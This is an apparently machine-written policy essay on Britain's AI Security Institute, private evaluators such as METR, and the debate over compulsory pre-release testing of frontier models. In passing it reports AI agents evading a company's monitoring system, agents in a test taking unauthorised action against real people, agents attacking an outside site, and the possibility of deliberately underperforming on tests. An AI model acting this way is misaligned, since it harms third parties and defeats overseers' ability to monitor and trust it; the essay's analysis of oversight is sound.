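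If AISI lost early access permanently, it could still test open-weight models. It has found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. If capability doubles every four months, as AISI estimated in April, a gap of four to seven months is a two- to threefold difference. Tests of open models would therefore give Britain a fair idea of what ordinary criminals could soon do, but only a late and rough idea of what the most dangerous new systems can do.

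### How deep does access go?

Anyone can test a released model by paying for access. From the day Fable 5.1 went on sale, AISI could have tested what an ordinary customer could get it to do. But when a model with safeguards refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers can't easily tell whether it is capable of planning one.

To measure what an attacker would gain by getting round a model's safeguards, testers need the developer to supply a version with the safeguards off or relaxed, as OpenAI did for the Zero Energy test. Without Mythos 5.1, AISI could look for ways round Fable 5.1's safeguards but could not properly measure that gain.

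Testers learn little from a model, even one without safeguards, about how the developer trained it or what it plans to release next. They need access to internal data and staff to learn this. On 15 October, three days after Narayan's speech, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

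METR soon published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Nobody could have reached this finding by using a finished model. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

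In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described similar agreements it made in November with METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive people), Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A two-month delay could matter more than a redaction, because OpenAI might have replaced the model by then.

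### Could private evaluators replace AISI?

The case for relying on private evaluators is stronger than it was a year ago. METR now appears to see more of Anthropic's internal work than AISI does, since developers don't tell AISI how they train their best models. METR also publishes findings that its hosts may not like, such as its conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast progress was accelerating. At OpenAI, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended the system to training runs it had not covered. The September request didn't stop American organisations from testing Mythos 5.1. If METR can do the work well and publish it, Britain might spend less on repeating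 tests.

But private evaluators work at the developer's invitation. The developer can choose them, agree a narrow scope and let the agreement lapse after a bad report. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large American banks, but those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't remove them. Private evaluators also have no duty to warn the British government. Hiring a British evaluator would not solve the problem of American control, because an order like the one in June, which barred foreign nationals, could exclude Apollo Research's London staff as easily as AISI's.

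A government can also give its own vetted staff secret information about biological weapons or attacks on British networks, which it would hesitate to give to a private organisation. AISI can combine this information with its test results and pass warnings straight to ministers and the NCSC. AISI also gives advice about the whole industry. At the end of November, it said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

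Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker in international research because neither the United States nor China created it. They suggest that it work on ways to verify developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. These might, for example, let AISI confirm that the model METR examined is the one the developer released. The government has promised details of its support for such work in the coming months.

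Private evaluators could therefore take over some of AISI's routine tests of what models can do, but not its work on secret threats or its advice to ministers. It would be sensible for METR and similar groups to carry out long investigations inside the companies while AISI concentrates on cyberattacks and biological weapons. AISI should also be able to read the embedded assessors' reports without redactions, under a duty of confidence, since it is a government institute and not a competitor that could use the evidence to build a better model. For now, each developer would have to agree to that as well.

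## The dispute over compulsory testing of frontier models

AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. Parliament could remove that choice by making pre-release testing a legal duty. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked developers to make independent pre-release testing normal practice. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said such testing should not be compulsory, because Britain might then lose the models it wanted to test.

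### Two years without a bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the aim in its first King's Speech, but no bill followed. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness reported rumours that the government had delayed its consultation until the new year. Ministers had said that the bill would deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to do much about systems such as ChatGPT. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants frontier developers to be required to hold a licence, says ministers also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. On 18 September 2026 the *Guardian* reported that plans for compulsory pre-release tests had lapsed under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor.

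The Conservative peer Lord Holmes has been trying to pass a much broader law since 2023. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. The Lords passed it in 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election, and he introduced it again in 2025. Bills from individual peers rarely become law without the government's support. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), Holmes was still calling for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach". The bill would matter more to a job applicant than to someone worried about biological weapons, and a person could support it while opposing compulsory tests of frontier models, or the reverse.

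The nearest British precedent for a law on testing models concerns images of child sexual abuse. Making or possessing such an image is a crime, so a tester who checked whether a model would produce one risked prosecution. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, so that ministers could authorise developers and child-protection charities to run this check. It is unclear whether the power is in force. The proposal protected authorised testers but did not oblige any developer to hand over a model, so it offers little precedent for compulsory testing.

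### AISI's letter

AISI's two directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The government published their letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

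De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far the acceleration would go and whether AI could one day build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they remained highly uncertain about that too.

METR independently found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which supports the first claim. The warning about control is a forecast, and no existing test could confirm it. This uncertainty is a good reason to test more, because testing is a small burden compared with an accident or a long pause in development. It is a weaker reason for detailed rules about what companies may build, because nobody knows yet which rules would help. Neither passage Burnham read out contains a call for compulsory testing.

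### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham, who had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, told the MPs that some people in the AI companies had also said that governments needed to step in. Their view deserves some weight, because they see more of the evidence than anyone outside the companies. But large companies can also have commercial reasons to want rules, since they can afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals.

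Burnham then proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. According to the Prime Minister's Office, they are:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors

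The third guardrail is the closest to compulsory testing, but it does not specify who chooses the experts or what happens if a developer refuses. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic. When Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, Burnham answered by describing conversations with the companies. The fourth guardrail is hard to reconcile with open-weight models. A developer can refuse to sell to a criminal, but it cannot control who uses a model after it has published the weights online.

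Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that year. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The government hasn't ruled out acting alone in the meantime. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Burnham wants to keep the ability to introduce protections before the negotiations end.

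### What the Business and Trade Committee wanted

Byrne's committee had published its own report, *Guardrails for growth*, twelve days before Burnham's announcement and only five weeks after its inquiry opened. The inquiry began on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and MPs put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

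The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Several of the ten gaps the Committee identified concern this problem. AISI has no legal right of access to models, no law requires independent checks of developers' safety claims, and developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release. Nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, which may be the most awkward gap because a regulator would need that limit to decide whether a model is too risky.

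Compulsory testing just before release would leave another gap, because it would come too late for a model that its developer had already used for months to write code or train a successor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a test at the point of release would not have prevented the attack. The Committee therefore also wants controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally, and better protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to notice a breach.

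The Joint Committee on Human Rights doubted that any one measure would be enough. It suggested that Britain might need five: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The committee of MPs and peers also argued in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that developers could too easily pass their liability on to organisations that use their systems. For example, a hospital may be legally responsible for what a faulty triage tool does to patients, but it can't inspect or repair the language model inside.

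### Reporting incidents under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has made more progress on incident reporting than on testing. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of these would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

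On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office said it would consider using this regime to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect essential services against AI systems that evade human control. It had not settled the details. As described, the Bill mainly covers organisations that might be attacked. A hospital could report that an AI agent had got into its records, but only the developer might know that the same agent had broken out of a test the week before. To learn about near misses, ministers would probably have to extend the duty to frontier developers.

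The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* shows what a public report on an AI incident might look like. It describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times on several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened. It published the report on 4 August, although no law required it to.

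A reporting duty should be much easier for developers to accept than a testing duty, because it doesn't delay a launch or require them to hand over a model. But it works only after something has gone wrong, and a company may not recognise a near miss or may have reasons not to look for one.

### The case for compulsion

The argument for compulsory testing has four premises: frontier models could do severe harm, nobody can undo a release, voluntary agreements can fail to give testers access, and AISI tests models well enough to justify making its tests compulsory.

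Metreweli gave the first premise the most attention. In CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026), she warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" and a period of cyber disruption. Constantin lists the dangers she had in mind, including faster access to chemical and biological weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure and on the cryptography that protects the economy.

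The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase, but probably not all of it, may be because organisations have learned to look for signs of AI. Burnham also said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it.

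The evidence for worse outcomes is mostly expert judgement. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a threat to the human species within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. The cyber risk alone is serious enough to justify a duty to test, even if that disagreement isn't settled.

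"Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said. This is true of open-weight models, since every copy keeps working whatever the developer does, but a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, so a criminal who used one to steal a hospital's records would still have them. Irreversibility is therefore a much better reason to test open-weight models before release than to test closed ones.

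AISI missed Mythos 5.1 in September, and this wasn't the first failure. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access for pre-release tests, and asked the next government to name any that had refused.

But a British law would secure access only in some cases. It could compel a reluctant developer, but it could not override an order from the White House. A company facing conflicting requirements from the two governments would have to break one country's rules or stay out of Britain. A testing duty tied to sales in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released it only in the United States. It would have covered Fable 5.1, but Parliament would have had to specify that AISI must get a version with the safeguards off.

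Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the purpose of the duty to test. If the purpose is only for AISI to look for dangerous capabilities, AISI is ready, at least for cyberattacks. But a licensing system needs tests good enough to justify passing a model, and those don't exist yet. According to Business Quarter, Metreweli compared AI testing with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The comparison supports the principle that outsiders should check, but aviation and medicines regulators have decades of experience of what makes a plane crash or a drug poisonous.

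AISI would also have to meet higher standards if it gained legal powers. Its agents' attacks on real people in July suggest that it needs to contain the agents better, although it handled the disclosure well. In September the MPs running an inquiry into AI and the workforce complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet them. That delay is just about tolerable from a small research institute, but it wouldn't be from a body that could hold up a company's product.

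Even if all four premises are true, a duty to test doesn't require anyone to act on the results. A compulsory test of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have found the same weaknesses as AISI's voluntary one, and Anthropic could still have launched them.

### Reynolds's case against a British law

Reynolds answered the calls for legislation on the BBC on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he thought a legal duty would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law alone. He saw the AI race as largely between the United States and China, and argued that if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", it would have rules but nobody to apply them to.

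Metreweli and Reynolds may disagree less than the headlines suggested. She asked companies to make testing the norm, while he objected to a statute. Both would presumably be content if every developer volunteered. They differ most on open-weight models. She wants testers to see these before release too, but their developers have the least reason to volunteer.

Reynolds is right that most frontier developers are based abroad, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that the companies behind most of the advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction. But Parliament often regulates what foreign companies sell in Britain. Foreign carmakers need approval before selling cars in Britain, and since July the financial regulators have had powers over four American cloud providers. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can likewise set the terms for AI sold in Britain.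 However, Parliament can't control how a company in San Francisco trains a model or uses it internally, so the Committee's ideas about internal use would be very hard for Britain to enforce alone.

He is probably also right that a British law would not slow the AI race. Britain is about 3% of the world economy, and neither the United States nor China would wait for it. This is a good objection to a British moratorium on training but a weak one to testing, because an early test is meant to give the NCSC, hospitals and banks some warning of what criminals may soon be able to do. They can use that warning even if OpenAI releases the model on schedule.

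Britain is not the only place considering such rules. In November a panel of experts made sweeping recommendations to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that they include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment; a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency; and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to act quickly. The recommendations are not yet law, but California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a law there would cover what a British law can't. Companies that already had to arrange independent tests at home would also have little reason to leave Britain because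 it required another.

### Would Britain lose the models?

Some evidence supports Reynolds's fear of losing access, which is central to his argument. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain in March 2023 but kept it out of the European Union until July, while Irish regulators asked questions about privacy. A company willing to withhold a product from a market that large could easily withhold one from Britain. However, Google did launch Bard in the EU less than four months after the British launch.

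A developer would stop selling in Britain only if complying cost it more than its British sales were worth. Sharing a model with AISI is a small burden, and several developers already do it. The burden would be greater if the duty put a company in conflict with the White House, or if dozens of other countries imposed the same duty and each required its own two weeks of testing. A British law could reduce this duplication by accepting tests that a trusted foreign institute had already run.

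Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access if a regulator is created, according to *Guardian* reporting cited by Constantin. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Developers currently give AISI things that a statute might not cover, such as versions of models with the safeguards off. A company dealing with a regulator may consult its lawyers and hand over the minimum. Banks, however, still talk to supervisors who can punish them. A law could also set a minimum and leave AISI free to negotiate for more.

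Britain needs the models, partly for defence. Two government pilots that used frontier AI to search the government's own systems for security flaws have helped to find and fix more than a thousand, according to the Cabinet Office. A law meant to improve security would harm it if it caused British defenders to lose a model that foreign attackers could still use. But Britain can also lose models without passing any law. In June an American order cut off its access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and good relations with developers would not have prevented this.

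### What a delay would cost

A rough calculation helps to compare the cost of waiting for a test with the cost of losing a model. The Committee converts OECD estimates into a gain of up to £38 billion in extra annual output with each year that passes, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Call the yearly increase $g$. If a law pushes every gain back by $t$ years, output in any given year is lower by about

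$$g\,t.$$

A two-week wait for every new model would cost about £1.5 billion a year (£38 billion × 14/365). If developers withdrew from Britain and everyone had to use open-weight models, the cost would be between £13 billion and £22 billion a year, based on the AI Security Institute's finding that those models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Both amounts are far too high because they start from the top of the OECD's range and assume that all of the gain comes from the newest models and that firms adopt each one the day it appears. Their ratio is more useful. Losing access would cost roughly nine to fifteen times as much as a two-week wait, so even a 10% risk of losing it would have about the same expected cost as the wait. Reynolds is therefore right to worry more about withdrawal than about delay, and a good law would give developers little reason to withdraw.

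A testing duty need not delay a model's release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra while OpenAI was presumably still preparing to release it. Delay does the most harm when a test holds back an urgently needed model, such as one that can find flaws in hospital software before criminals do. Letting approved defenders use a model while AISI tests it would avoid much of that harm, and Anthropic has already released models in stages.

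Tests could also speed up adoption if they made people trust AI more. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Kanishka Narayan told MPs that Britain would benefit from AI "only if people adopt it with trust". Tests could plausibly have this effect in hospitals and banks, which have to justify what they buy, but there is little evidence that most users would wait for AISI's assessment of a chatbot before using it.

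### Four designs

The choice isn't simply between voluntary testing and a licence for every model. Parliament and the government have at least four options, and they treat open-weight models very differently:

| Design | What it would require | After a bad result | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to share models | Developers give AISI a model before selling it in Britain | AISI warns the developer and ministers | Useful only before the weights are public |
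| Duty to publish results | Developers publish what their tests found | Customers and regulators decide what to do | AISI can check the results after release |
| Power to delay release | Developers wait if ministers order it | Ministers hold back the launch | Most valuable, but hard to enforce abroad |
| International standards | Governments agree on tests and apply them at home | Each government decides | Could reach Chinese developers if China agrees |

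A duty to share models would solve the problem AISI had in September with a reluctant developer. It could give AISI a fixed period for testing, perhaps two weeks, after which the developer could launch even if AISI had not finished. The deadline would put pressure on AISI and protect companies from delays if AISI were overstretched. For open-weight models, the duty matters only before publication, since anyone can test a model once it is online. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in Britain could ignore the duty. Parliament could place duties on cloud companies that offer such a developer's model to British customers, but a criminal could still download it from a foreign website.

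A duty to publish would help buyers most. The triage tool's supplier could compare the models available to it, and a sector regulator would know which weaknesses to ask about. But attackers can learn from detailed results, and a company that must publish every fault it finds may search less thoroughly. Developers could publish a summary and give AISI the rest. This option suits open-weight models best, because AISI can repeat the tests on the public version and catch a developer that exaggerated, although it would not make a dangerous model less available.

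A power to delay release is the only one of the four that would let British ministers hold back a launch themselves, and the easiest to misuse. If developers released 40 models a year, two of them dangerous enough to hold back, and tests caught 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, ministers would delay an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 acceptable ones each year. About two-thirds of the delays would be mistakes. That might still be worthwhile if the delays were short and the harm they prevented was severe. The law would need to define severe harm, limit how long a delay could last and allow a quick appeal to a court.

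The case for delay is strongest for open-weight models because their release is irreversible, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger safeguards for such releases. But Britain has the least power over these models, since it could stop a company in London from publishing weights but not one in Hangzhou. A strict British rule might drive open-weight developers out of Britain and leave British users with the same risks from foreign models.

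Only international standards could close that gap. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Manchester Compact could in principle cover nearly all frontier developers, closed and open. But the two countries would have to agree on what to test and let outsiders check, and Chinese companies gain many users by releasing their model weights for free. Agreement may not come in 2027, or may be only a statement with no means of enforcement. AISI can at least supply the technical part of the standards. If governments ran the same tests in the same way, they could accept each other's results, and developers would not have to repeat the tests in every country.

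Any of the laws would also have to define a frontier model. ControlAI would use thresholds for computing power and scores on general tests. A computing threshold is easy to check but goes out of date as developers learn to train good models with less computing power. Test scores measure more directly what a model can do, but a company could deliberately make its model score badly. The law could instead let ministers update the definition by secondary legislation, with a short list of models that AISI thinks could do serious harm.

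The duty to share models has the strongest case for being introduced first, because it would require little more of developers than several already do and would give Britain the information it would need before using any stronger power. Parliament could also address Reynolds's objection to acting alone by passing the duty now but letting ministers bring it into force only once California, or another place too important for developers to leave, has adopted a similar one.
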